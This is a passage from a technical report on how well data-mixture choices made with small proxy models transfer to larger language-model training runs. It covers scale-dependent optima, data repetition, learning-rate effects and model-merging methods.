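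The RegMix experiment at 7 billion parameters has the same limitation, since Liu and colleagues compared only two mixtures. They also found that the chosen mixture's lead did not shrink as training continued to 100 billion tokens.

In actual model development, the jump in compute from proxy to target is much larger than in these tests. In the *Olmix* test of proxy size, the target used about 1,100 times as much compute as the 30-million-parameter proxy. The factor was 390,000 in the earlier example with a 7-billion-parameter target, and it would be about 2.1 million for the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, if trained on 6 trillion tokens. The tests also leave out most of the data repetition in such long runs, and DataDecide kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed.

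A recent case suggests that a ranking from small models may not hold for much larger ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the university's K2 Team chose among three data mixtures for models of up to 32 billion parameters. One mixture had more web text (36.8% of tokens), another had more mathematics, and the third had more instruction data, meaning examples of requests and answers (13.1%, compared with 4.1% in the web-heavy mixture).

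For each mixture, the team trained 33 small models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 59 billion tokens. They extrapolated the losses to 20 trillion tokens and converted them into benchmark scores with regressions fitted to other runs, which used models with up to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average score on 13 benchmarks.

| Mixture | 1.5B, measured | 3.6B, predicted | 7B, predicted | 31.2B, predicted |
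|---|---|---|---|---|
| More web text | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| More instruction data | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

In the measured runs, the mixture with more instruction data led at every checkpoint, so the team would have chosen it if they had relied on the ranking at 1.5 billion parameters. They instead followed the prediction and adopted the web-heavy mixture. The mathematics-heavy mixture ranked between these two each time.

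The predictions extend to about 20 times the largest fitted model size and 340 times the largest fitted token count. The web-heavy mixture's predicted lead is almost the same at all three sizes, between 2.2 and 2.3 points. Model size therefore seems to have little to do with the reversal, which must come mainly from the much longer training or from errors in the prediction procedure. To tell these apart, one could use the same procedure to predict the scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs and check whether it ranks the mixtures in their measured order. A direct test would require training a second large model on a competing mixture, but the team trained its large models only on mixtures derived from the web-heavy one.

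## Why the best mixture can change with scale

In the K2-Horizon predictions, the ranking of two mixtures reversed, and model size seemed to contribute little to the change. A longer run can reverse a ranking by itself if the benefit from some domains levels off sooner than the benefit from others. Larger models can also learn things that small ones lack the capacity to learn, and small datasets start to repeat as runs get longer. These effects differ a lot in how much a developer loses by keeping the proxy's mixture.

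### Domains that level off at different rates

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, describe the first effect with a simple model. Suppose that a run draws Nᵢ tokens from domain i, and that each domain adds its own term to the loss. The best mixture for a budget of N tokens then minimises

β₁ × N₁^(−γ₁) + … + βₘ × Nₘ^(−γₘ), where N₁ + … + Nₘ = N

Here βᵢ sets the size of domain i's term and γᵢ sets how fast it shrinks. At the best mixture, one more token must lower the loss by the same amount whichever domain it comes from. If it didn't, moving a token from one domain to another would help. The first-order condition is therefore that

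βᵢ × γᵢ × Nᵢ^(−γᵢ − 1)

has the same value for every domain. If the best amount of domain b grows by a factor of m, the best amount of domain a grows by a factor of m^((γ_b + 1)/(γ_a + 1)). Two domains keep the same proportions only if their γs are equal. Otherwise the one with the smaller γ, whose term shrinks more slowly, takes a growing share.

If two domains have β₁ = β₂ = 1, γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.25, the condition becomes N₁ = 2^(2/3) × N₂^(5/6). The token counts below are in arbitrary units.

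| Budget | Best N₁ | Best N₂ | Share of domain 1 | Lowest loss | Loss if domain 1 stays at 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.59 | 1.59 | 1 | 61% | 1.794 | 1.794 |
| 32 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| 1,536 | 512 | 1,024 | 33% | 0.221 | 0.235 |

The first domain's best share falls from 61% to 33% as the budget grows about 590-fold. At the largest budget, a developer who kept the 61% mixture would need about 25% more tokens to match the loss of the 33% mixture.

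Kang and colleagues prove that the best mixtures at two budgets determine the best mixture at any larger one. For each domain, take the amount at the second budget and multiply it by a power of its growth since the first:

new Nᵢ = Nᵢ(second) × (Nᵢ(second) / Nᵢ(first))^k

For any positive k, the formula gives the best mixture for the total of the new amounts, and the developer doesn't need to know the βs or γs. In the table, the amounts grow by factors of 10.08 and 16 between the first two rows. With k = 1.5, the formula gives 16 × 32 = 512 and 16 × 64 = 1,024, which are the amounts in the third row.

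The formula also magnifies errors. Extrapolating from optima at 0.3 and 0.6 billion tokens to a run of 10 billion requires a k of about 4, which turns a 10% error in one growth factor into an error of nearly 50%. The theorem also assumes that each domain affects the loss separately. Kang and colleagues offer an extension to domains that share skills, but its proof requires the matrix linking domains to skills to be diagonal, which means that no skills are shared. When domains do share skills, the formula is only an approximation.

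To find the best mixture at each of its two starting budgets, AutoScale trains one model on equal shares of all domains and two more for each domain, one with three times that domain's data and one with a third of it. For RedPajama's seven domains, this takes 15 runs per budget. AutoScale then fits a power law to each domain's results. The resulting mixtures were tested on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

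| Mixture | Perplexity after 0.3B tokens | Perplexity after 1.2B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| RegMix, fitted at 0.3B | 46.56 | 27.86 |
| AutoScale's choice for 0.3B | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| AutoScale's choice for 1.2B | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each AutoScale mixture performed best at the budget it was meant for, but the reversal is small. At 1.2 billion tokens the gap is 0.12 in perplexity, or about 0.004 in loss, which is less than the differences Zhou and colleagues saw between repeated runs in their own experiments. The mixture chosen at 0.3 billion tokens still gave 89% of the improvement over equal shares.

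The reported gains are bigger at larger budgets. After 3 billion tokens, the extrapolated mixture had an average perplexity of 21.1, compared with 21.7 for both DoReMi and RegMix, and it reached their final scores in 25% and 28% fewer steps, respectively. After 10 billion tokens, it was at least 28% faster than every alternative. The extrapolation moved weight from Wikipedia and scientific papers, which helped most in short runs, to the web collections C4 and CommonCrawl.

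These comparisons don't isolate the value of extrapolating, because none of the alternatives at 3 billion tokens is AutoScale's own small-budget mixture, and RegMix was fitted to only 15 runs instead of its usual 512. The ranking also depends on how one averages across domains. Averaging perplexities gives most weight to the domains with the highest perplexity, such as C4, where AutoScale did well. If one averages the losses (the logarithms of the perplexities) instead, AutoScale scores 2.954, behind DoReMi at 2.941 and RegMix at 2.932.

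### What a small model has no room for

Model size can change the best mixture even when the number of tokens stays the same. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that how much knowledge a model learns from a mixture can jump as the model grows or as the share of knowledge-rich data rises. The threshold frequency for this jump is related to model size by a power law.

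A simple picture of learning produces such a threshold. Suppose that the k-th most common pattern in web text has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), that each occurrence of an unlearned pattern adds the same amount to the loss, and that a model can learn at most M patterns. The model minimises its loss by learning the M most frequent patterns. Now add a set of facts that are all equally rare. The model learns them only if each fact is more frequent than the rarest web pattern it would otherwise learn, whose frequency is proportional to M^(−α). Below that frequency, the model learns none of the facts, however long it trains. If α is 1.5, a model that can learn 16 times as many patterns can learn facts that are 64 times rarer.

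All the small proxies in a developer's swarm may fall below the threshold. The fact-rich dataset then looks useless at every share tested, and no surrogate fitted to those runs can predict that a larger model would benefit from it.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* turns the idea of limited room into a mixing law, CAMEL. It treats text as a blend of hidden skills, with ηᵢ the share of skill i in the training mixture. A model of size M divides its capacity among the skills to minimise its training loss. If the skills are about equally hard and their shares vary only a little, the validation loss is approximately

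loss = C + the sum over skills of Kᵢ / (ηᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ)

The best mixture changes with M unless every βᵢ is the same, in which case a larger M shrinks all the terms by the same factor.

As evidence for uneven allocation, the paper compares models of three sizes trained on the same blend of mathematics and knowledge data. On mathematics, going from the small to the large model lowered the loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. On knowledge data, the ratio was 4.3. Uneven allocation would explain the difference, but so would loss falling at different rates on the two kinds of text as models grow.

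The main test covers mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller set of better data. The team fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters and chose a mixture for a 55-billion-parameter model. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (1.2 billion in the largest). The table gives the weighted average score on seven benchmarks.

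| How the mixture was chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| By hand, then grid search on the target model | 49.6% |
| Best mixture on small models, kept unchanged | 51.4% |
| Exponential law | 51.9% |
| Law from Shukor and colleagues | 52.6% |
| CAMEL | 53.2% |

Adjusting the mixture for model size gained 1.8 points over keeping the small models' mixture. Some of that gain may come from a better allocation of runs, because CAMEL concentrated its runs on the smallest and largest proxies while the other methods spread theirs evenly. According to the fitted law, the best share of knowledge data rises with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall.

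### Two theories of mixing

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* also treats patterns as competing for a model's limited capacity, and assumes that domains share their common patterns but not their rare ones. One of its results is that this competition alone doesn't change the best mixture with scale if the goal is to minimise a weighted average of the domain losses. When each domain's share of the training data equals its weight in that average, the model divides its capacity so as to minimise exactly that average, so no other mixture can do better at any model size.

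The argument also applies to the allocation problem behind CAMEL whenever the available datasets can reproduce the desired blend of skills. In that case, the shift that CAMEL predicts must come from something else. It may come from how CAMEL converts losses into benchmark accuracy. The conversion follows an S-shaped curve, so different benchmarks have the most to gain as models improve.

The theory therefore adds a second term, for the noise that comes from seeing too few examples:

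lossᵢ ≈ cᵢ × xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ × (D × pᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the capacity that the model gives to domain i, D is the number of training tokens and pᵢ is the domain's share. The noise term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn. In a very large model the capacity term disappears, which leaves AutoScale's problem. With a very large number of tokens the noise term disappears, and the best shares are the weights the developer started with. Between these extremes, the best mixture depends on both model size and token count.

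This formula fits well with few coefficients. On RegMix's 64 models of 1 billion parameters, its average error on new mixtures was 1.5% with 85 coefficients, compared with 2.2% for a law from Shukor and colleagues with 595. The paper also compares a mixture chosen for the small scale with one adjusted for the large scale, which AutoScale did not do. The adjusted mixture gave a lower loss in both tests, one going from 200 million to 700 million parameters and the other from 122 million to 1 billion. But in the second test it only tied with a mixture from a law that predicts the same best mixture at every scale, although that law had the advantage of being fitted to larger runs.

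The other theory, from *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes when adding an auxiliary domain makes loss fall at a faster rate, instead of just lowering it by a constant factor. The paper studies linear regression with n samples from the target domain and n^γ from the auxiliary domain. In each domain, the strength of the k-th most prominent pattern falls as a power of k, with exponent α₁ in the target domain and α₂ in the auxiliary one.

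The error falls faster with the mixture than with either dataset alone only if α₁ − α₂ exceeds 1 and γ lies between a certain threshold and 1. The first condition means that the auxiliary data is much richer in patterns that are rare in the target domain. With α₁ = 3.2 and α₂ = 1.2, as in one of the paper's simulations, and γ = 0.8, the error falls as n^(−0.77) with target data alone, n^(−0.80) with auxiliary data alone and n^(−0.90) with both. A mixture with fixed shares corresponds to γ = 1, and its rate only matches that of the better dataset.

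Wu and colleagues also trained an 81.5-million-parameter language model, with StackExchange as the target domain and the rest of SlimPajama as auxiliary data. Mixing made the loss fall faster when the amount of auxiliary data grew as the amount of target data raised to the power 1.25, but not when the exponent was 0.75 or 1.75. Since 1.25 is outside the theorem's range, the experiment supports only the general idea that the relative growth of the two datasets matters.

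### Laws with a fixed optimum

If the best mixture moves, a law that keeps it fixed should do badly at large scale. Shukor and colleagues tested this with the two formulas mentioned at the start of the report. With M for the number of parameters, D for tokens and pᵢ for shares, the additive law is

loss = E + 1/(C₁ × p₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖ × pₖ^γₖ) + A/M^α + B/D^β

Only the second term depends on the mixture, so the difference in loss between two mixtures is the same at every scale and their order cannot change. The formula therefore expresses the second premise.

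The joint law replaces the constants A and B with functions of the mixture:

A = (a₁p₁ + … + aₖpₖ)^u and B = (b₁p₁ + … + bₖpₖ)^v

Under the joint law, the mixture affects how much a model improves with more parameters and tokens, so the best mixture depends on both. For models of text and images, the fitted law predicted that the best mixture would contain less interleaved data (web pages with text and pictures in sequence) as the token count grew.

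BiMix, in the form that *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* gives, multiplies the two effects instead of adding them:

lossᵢ = (B/D^β + E) × C/pᵢ^γ

More data from a domain is always better for that domain, at any scale. The best mixture for an average over several domains can still change with scale, because the factor in brackets may shrink faster for some domains than for others.

Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws to text models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The joint law is more flexible and always fitted the small runs at least as well as the additive law. On the large models, the additive law had the smaller error on five of the seven text domains. The joint law was better on arXiv and on Wikipedia, where its error was 2.1%, compared with 4.5% for the additive law.

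The team then used the additive law to choose mixtures for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 150 billion tokens. The mixture that minimised average loss scored 56 on a group of language tasks, compared with 53 for equal shares and 52 for the dataset's natural proportions. A mixture chosen to minimise loss on a small set of high-quality instruction data scored 58. Changing the goal added 2 points, about as much as the 3 points gained by using the first mixture instead of equal shares.

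A fixed optimum can do this well partly because loss is nearly flat around the best mixture. The additive law's optimum is roughly the average of the best mixtures at the scales used to fit it, and its regret stays small as long as the true optimum changes slowly with scale. The near-tie in text-and-image models and the tiny reversal in GPT-2 Large both fit this explanation.

### Scarce data that starts to repeat

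All of these results assume unlimited fresh text from every domain, which Shukor and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for scarce, high-quality sources. When a domain is small, keeping its share fixed means repeating its text more times as the training run gets longer, and the best share can change substantially.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the best mixture changed with the length of the training run. Their WikiText collection has 117 million tokens. When the 1.17-billion-parameter model was trained on about 234 million tokens, the best mixture was WikiText alone, which meant two passes over the collection. In the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, using WikiText alone would have meant 32 passes. The best mixture for that run contained only 15% WikiText, or just under five passes.

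*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, that mixed a limited set of German, mathematical or other specialised text with unlimited general web text. The best number of passes over the specialised text reached 15 to 20, well above the four that developers often use as a limit. That limit comes from experiments in which all the data repeats, whereas in these runs the fresh web text delayed overfitting. The models were scored only on the specialised text, so a developer who also cares about other domains would want fewer passes.

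At a given token count, larger models overfit sooner but still reached a lower loss than smaller ones. With 50 million tokens of German, the best German share of the training data was 9.5% for a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes through the German text. Training the larger model with the smaller model's share would take about 100 passes.

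To predict the best share, Sedova and colleagues count repeated tokens at a discount. If a run makes r passes through a dataset of S tokens, the data is worth

S × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

fresh tokens, where r₁ is a fitted constant. If r₁ were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6 fresh datasets, 20 passes would be worth 9.5, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11. The law multiplies this amount by a factor for how useful the scarce text is compared with web text, adds the fresh web tokens, and puts the total, D_eff, into a power law:

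loss = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

The last term is a penalty that grows with the scarce domain's share, h.

The team also calculated how much training would be wasted by using each law to choose the share, by finding how much earlier a run with the best share would have reached the same loss. Using a version of Shukor and colleagues' approach, which counts every repeated token as new, wasted a median of 88% of the tokens, while using the new law still wasted 26%. The new law's advantage shrinks when it predicts the loss of a larger model than any it was fitted to. On German text, it explained 65% of the (weighted) variation in that model's loss, against 59% for the law that ignores repetition. On mathematics, it explained 73%, against 71%.

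A developer can also avoid the problem without a law by making the short run repeat its data as often as the long run will. Zhou and colleagues used one sixteenth of WikiText in a run one sixteenth as long, so any given share of WikiText in the mixture meant the same number of passes over it in both runs. This reduced the error in the recommended share of web text from 85 percentage points to 10 for the 1.17-billion-parameter model and from 75 to 5 for the 757-million-parameter model, but increased it from 25 to 55 for a 30-million-parameter model.

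Without this adjustment, the team could still get close by finding the best mixture at several run lengths and extending the trend. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, using two lengths reduced the error to 9 points, and using four reduced it to about 1. But for each mixture tried, two lengths use 19% of the full run's tokens and four use 94%.

Matching the number of passes removes only the difference in run length. Zhou and colleagues used the same model size for the short and long runs, so they didn't test whether a mixture chosen with a smaller model would work well for a larger one. Their full-length runs in the table near the start of the report suggest it might not. The best mixture for the 124-million-parameter model was a poor one for the 1.17-billion-parameter model, even though any given share meant the same number of passes for both.

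## How training settings change which data looks best

A proxy run can also differ from the target run in its training settings, mainly the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes before each parameter update) and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). Wang and colleagues point out that data teams compare recipes under shared settings that the training team later changes, so a recipe can win just because it suits the settings used in the comparison.

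They therefore restate the goal. Let L(D, λ) be the target model's validation loss after training on dataset D with settings λ. The usual comparison looks for the dataset with the lowest L(D, λ₀), where λ₀ is one fixed choice of settings. The revised goal is to find the dataset with the lowest value of

min over λ of L(D, λ)

which is the best loss the model can reach on that dataset after tuning.

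### Two reversals

Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on two versions of DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text. The original drops a page if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters. The stricter version lowers that limit to 8% and also tightens the limits for sequences of up to ten words. The original gave a better validation loss and better average accuracy on five benchmarks at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the stricter version did better at the higher one.

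The second case uses RedPajama-V2, a web collection that sorts pages by how well a simple model of Wikipedia text predicts them. The team made six recipes, in which the better-rated pages supplied between 50% and 100% of the data, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on each. At a learning rate of 0.003, the 70% recipe looked best. After the team tuned the rate for each recipe, the 50% recipe was best, and the 70% recipe's loss was more than 0.05 higher. Recipes with more of the better-rated pages needed higher learning rates, so using the same high rate for every recipe favoured them. This reversal is less worrying than the one for DCLM, because 0.003 is three times the highest rate the team considered when tuning its target models.

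### Why the learning rate can reverse an order

A single training step shows how this can happen. The step moves the parameters against the gradient of the training loss, by a distance proportional to the learning rate η. The validation loss then changes by approximately

−ηg + (η²/2)c

Here g is the inner product of the gradients on the training and validation text, the same kind of quantity that DoGE uses. It is large when a step that helps on the training text also helps on the validation text. The curvature term c measures how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets longer. Noise from small batches adds to c.

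Suppose, using invented numbers, that dataset A has g = 1.0 and c = 20, and dataset B has g = 0.9 and c = 10. The change in loss with A minus the change with B is −0.1η + 5η², which is zero at η = 0.02. A lowers the loss more below that rate, and B lowers it more above it.

| Learning rate | Change with A | Change with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0010 | −0.0009 | A |
| 0.01 | −0.0090 | −0.0085 | A |
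| 0.02 | −0.0160 | −0.0160 | tie |
| 0.05 | −0.0250 | −0.0325 | B |
| 0.09 | −0.0090 | −0.0405 | B |

Each dataset's best learning rate is g/c, which is 0.05 for A and 0.09 for B. At these rates, B lowers the loss by 0.0405 and A lowers it by 0.025. B is therefore the better dataset under the revised goal, even though A lowers the loss more at every rate below 0.02. The expansion explains why rankings reverse, but only full training runs can show whether to trust the ranking at low rates.

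### Twenty-three recipes with tuned targets

Wang and colleagues compared 23 data recipes: ten mixtures of Pile domains, three public web datasets, the six RedPajama-V2 recipes and four variants of DCLM. The proxy models had 70 or 125 million parameters and came from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. The main target models had 774 million and 1 billion parameters. For each recipe, the team tuned the target model over all 72 combinations of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three levels of weight decay.

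At standard learning rates (0.0003 for two of the proxies and 0.001 for the third), the rank correlation between the proxies and the tuned 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxies. Correlations also improved on nearly every validation domain and benchmark, many of which had correlations near zero or negative at the standard rates.

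At standard learning rates, even the best of the proxy's top few recipes could have a target loss more than 0.25 above that of the best recipe overall, which means a perplexity at least 28% higher. This gap was consistently smaller at low learning rates.

Low learning rates also made the rankings vary less between random seeds. The other settings had less effect. With a low learning rate, the correlation stayed above 0.90 for batch sizes from 32 to 256 and for weight decay from 0.001 to 1. In a smaller test with 14 recipes and a 410-million-parameter target, the correlation stayed above 0.85 when the proxies trained on up to 160 tokens per parameter.

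No run repeated any data. There seems to be no published replication with targets above 1 billion parameters.

### Training the proxies very slowly

The proposed remedy is to train the proxies at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, one or two orders of magnitude below the usual choice, and change nothing else. The closer two datasets are in g, the lower the rate has to be before g determines their order. But the rate can't be too low, because in 32-bit arithmetic an update smaller than about 10⁻⁷ is lost to rounding when the parameter is around 1.

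The proxy runs can also be short. An earlier version of the paper, *How to Recommend a Dataset for Model Training Team?* (2025), reports that a useful ranking appears after a few hundred steps, but the later version gives more cautious results. With low learning rates, the ranking after 3,000 of 11,000 steps had a correlation above 0.95 with the tuned target model's ranking. The ranking after 1,000 steps was noticeably worse, apparently because the learning rate was still rising to its peak. Shortening this warm-up from 2,000 steps to 200 made the early ranking about as good as the later ones.

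To check the explanation, Wang and colleagues added up g over the first 2,000 steps for each recipe. At low learning rates, the totals for the small and large models had a correlation above 0.98. The small model's totals also predicted the tuned target's ranking with a correlation of about 0.88, even at higher learning rates, where the correlation for the proxy's own loss fell below 0.4. A proxy trained at a low learning rate therefore mostly measures how closely the training data resembles the validation text, as the model represents them, so the quality of the ranking is limited by the choice of validation text.

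This is also a reason to doubt that the remedy works for setting mixture shares. The gradient on a mixture is the weighted average of the gradients on its domains, so for a single step the same is true of g. The mixture's g is therefore highest when all the data comes from the domain with the highest g. Over many steps the domains' g values change, which can make a blend better, but they change less when the learning rate is low. Wang and colleagues tested the remedy on finished recipes, not in a search with a fitted surrogate. They suggest revisiting the mixing methods with tuned proxies, since RegMix and similar methods all train their proxies with fixed settings.

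### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues also prove a result for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks that train only the second layer and keep the first layer's random weights fixed. If the network is wide enough and the number of training steps T is large enough, then of two datasets, the one with the lower best achievable validation loss also has the lower expected validation loss at any learning rate between c₀/T and a fixed upper limit.

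The proof bounds how far each expected loss can be from its best achievable value. This distance comes mainly from the network's limited width, incomplete training and batch noise. With enough width and steps, each loss differs from its best value by at most a third of the gap between the two best values, so the losses keep the same order as the best values.

Language models don't meet several of the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that every input has a single correct output, but a passage of text can continue in many ways. It also assumes that each dataset covers the whole input space and that a wide enough network can learn it perfectly. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate how large a proxy must be.

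The theorem also sets a lower limit on the learning rate, which ensures that even slow training runs long enough to come close to fitting the data. The practical remedy, by contrast, leaves the proxy barely trained. Adam, the type of optimiser used in these experiments, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 11,000 steps at 10⁻⁶ move a parameter by about 0.01 at most. The support for the remedy therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

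### Why DataDecide's 80% is a different measurement

DataDecide's proxies ordered about 80% of recipe pairs correctly. Wang and colleagues' correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to ordering about 78% and 88% of pairs correctly, by the same bell-curve conversion as before. These figures don't show that lowering the learning rate would raise DataDecide's accuracy from 80% to 88%.

DataDecide used the same settings for every recipe at the target size too. Its figure therefore measures how often recipes trained with shared settings keep their order when the model grows to 1 billion parameters. If a recipe ranks higher at both sizes only because it suits those settings, that still counts as agreement. Wang and colleagues tuned the target model separately for each recipe, so their correlation falls if either the larger size or the tuning changes the order. The two studies also used different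 recipes and scores. DataDecide measured accuracy on ten benchmarks, while Wang and colleagues' main correlations use loss on the Pile.

A developer who tunes the target model's training settings to its data needs the second measurement, while one who takes the settings from a general formula regardless of the data is closer to DataDecide's situation.

### How much the best settings depend on the data

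Such formulas can work well. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models and fitted

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table and D is the number of training tokens. Neither formula includes the mixture. The team then changed the training data in three ways, by adding Chinese text, by raising code to 32% and by raising it to 57%. Each time, the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.25% of the lowest found in a full search.

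At a loss of 2.3, an error of 0.25% is about 0.006. That could reorder two good mixtures, since neighbouring mixtures in earlier sections often differed by less, but it could not hide a difference of 0.25 in loss between recipes. Shared settings could cause a mistake that large only if they were far from the best settings for some of the recipes.

Using the same training settings for every dataset is more likely to distort the comparison in a small proxy model than in a large target model, because fewer settings work well in small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with randomly drawn settings and measured what share came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

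An alternative to low learning rates is to tune every proxy to its recipe. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings per model size to fit an accurate scaling law, and with 16 they couldn't fit one reliably. The same search for 23 recipes would take 5,888 runs. By their estimate, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million or 1,024 runs at 34 million. The search would therefore take about 9% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run with 4-million-parameter proxies, and nearly six times the compute of such a run with 34-million-parameter proxies. However, Lourie and colleagues don't recommend their method for choosing data. They assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which holds only if the training data stays the same.

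Other experiments suggest that the best learning rate often stays the same when the data changes. *OptiSelect* (2026) tested four learning rates with each of seven optimisers on 124-million-parameter models. Each optimiser's best rate was the same with ordinary training as with the paper's data-selection method. However, the four rates were widely spaced, so the test could have missed a small shift, and the two rates that reversed the DCLM ranking were close together.

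When data repeats, the number of passes may be the setting that needs tuning. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tuned the settings for 15 combinations of real and synthetic text. The best learning rate was 0.003 for 13 of them and 0.001 for the other two, but the best number of passes through the real text ranged from 4 to 32. A comparison that gave every combination the same number of passes would have favoured some of them. Low learning rates are not known to prevent this bias, because the experiments that support them never repeated data.

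### When the mixture changes during training

Many developers save their best data for the end of training, when the learning rate is usually falling. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that how the rate falls can determine which order of the data works best. In the main experiment, the team took a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on 21 billion more. In one setting, 10% of those 21 billion tokens were mathematical text, which the team either saved for a final stage containing only mathematics or introduced earlier, mixed with web text.

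Mixing the mathematics with the other data gave lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the additional training, but saving it all for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. The same reversal appeared with larger amounts of mathematics and in mixture-of-experts models.

The size of the updates explains much of this. If the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero over training, it averages 5% of the peak during the last 10% of training. A half-and-half mixture spreads the same mathematics data over the last 20%, where the average rate is twice as high. Luo and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, based on experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models.

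In all 19 comparisons of when to start lowering the learning rate, the best choice was to keep it high after mathematics data was added and lower it only during the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. A data team that compares data orders under one learning-rate schedule can therefore pick an order that performs worse than an alternative once the training team changes that schedule. Wang and colleagues leave mixtures that change during training to future work. A uniformly low learning rate is unlikely to solve this problem, because the outcome depends on how the rate changes during the run.

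## Methods that rely less on small separate models

The proxies in earlier sections differed from their targets in size, run length and training settings, and each difference could change which data looked best. Some newer methods search for a mixture using models of the target's size, adjust the mixture while the target trains, or switch to a few large runs once small ones add little. Others still use a small model but rely on it for less. Each method makes its own assumption, often in place of the assumption that mixtures keep their ranking as models grow.

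### Averaging the parameters of specialised models

Training a large model on each of 100 mixtures takes too much compute, but training one on each of seven domains may not. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, do this and then imitate mixtures by merging the models, which means averaging their parameters. Their method, DeMix, has four steps:

- Train a base model with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of general text.
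- For each of seven datasets, train a copy of the base model on 30 billion more tokens, half from that dataset and half general text.
- To imitate a mixture with shares p₁ to p₇, multiply every parameter of model i by pᵢ and add up the results.
- Score many merged models on nine benchmarks, fit a surrogate to the results and search it in rounds, as CLIMB does.

Testing another mixture then takes only a benchmark run, which uses as much compute as training on 13 million tokens.

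Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, explain why averaging can work. After T steps at learning rate η, the parameters of a model trained only on domain i are approximately

θ₀ − ηTgᵢ + ½(ηT)²Hᵢgᵢ

Here θ₀ is the shared starting point, gᵢ is the gradient on domain i and Hᵢ is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives). Averaging these models with weights pᵢ gives the same gradient term as training on the mixture. The merged model differs from the trained one only by

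½(ηT)² × [Σ pᵢHᵢgᵢ − (Σ pᵢHᵢ)(Σ pⱼgⱼ)]

This difference is zero if all domains have the same curvature, and halving the length of training cuts it to a quarter. Merging therefore assumes that training moves the parameters only a little, instead of assuming rank preservation. In DeMix, the total change was about 10% of the old and new parameters' combined size, or roughly 20% of the old parameters' size, which is not negligible.

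Shorter training would make the approximation better but the specialists weaker. To test the method, Li and colleagues trained 96 models of the same size on random mixtures, using 50 billion tokens for each model. The merged models' rank correlation with these 96 models was 0.55 when each specialist had trained on 2 billion tokens, 0.81 with 30 billion and 0.80 with 50 billion. The table compares merging with ordinary proxies, which also have 1.7 billion parameters.

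| Proxies | Tokens for the search | Rank correlation, all mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 trained on 2B tokens each | 224B | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 trained on 12B tokens each | 1,344B | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 112 merged from seven models | 211B | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The correlations are averages over general, code and mathematics benchmarks. Among the best quarter of mixtures, the merged models' correlation on general benchmarks was zero, so only the code and mathematics results were useful for choosing between them. The number of tokens required also grows with the number of domains, reaching 451 billion for 15 domains.

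MergeMix applies the same idea to mid-training. It uses four domains and trains each specialist on fewer than 5 billion tokens. Across 12 mixtures, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the results of full training runs. Training the specialists took 20 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for ten full trials of 200 billion each.

Wang and colleagues also trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the mixture they had found with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it did better than a hand-tuned mixture. This is a mild test of transfer, because both are mixture-of-experts models that use 1.4 billion parameters per token. When they repeated the search halfway through a run, the best mixture had hardly changed.

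### Averaging predictions instead

Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, also train one model per domain, but average the models' predictions. If fᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives to a text y, they choose the shares that minimise the average over the target texts of

−log(p₁f₁(y) + … + pₘfₘ(y))

This function is convex in the shares, so a simple gradient method can find its minimum without a swarm or a surrogate. Belenki and colleagues' method, by contrast, uses such averages only as an input to a regression.

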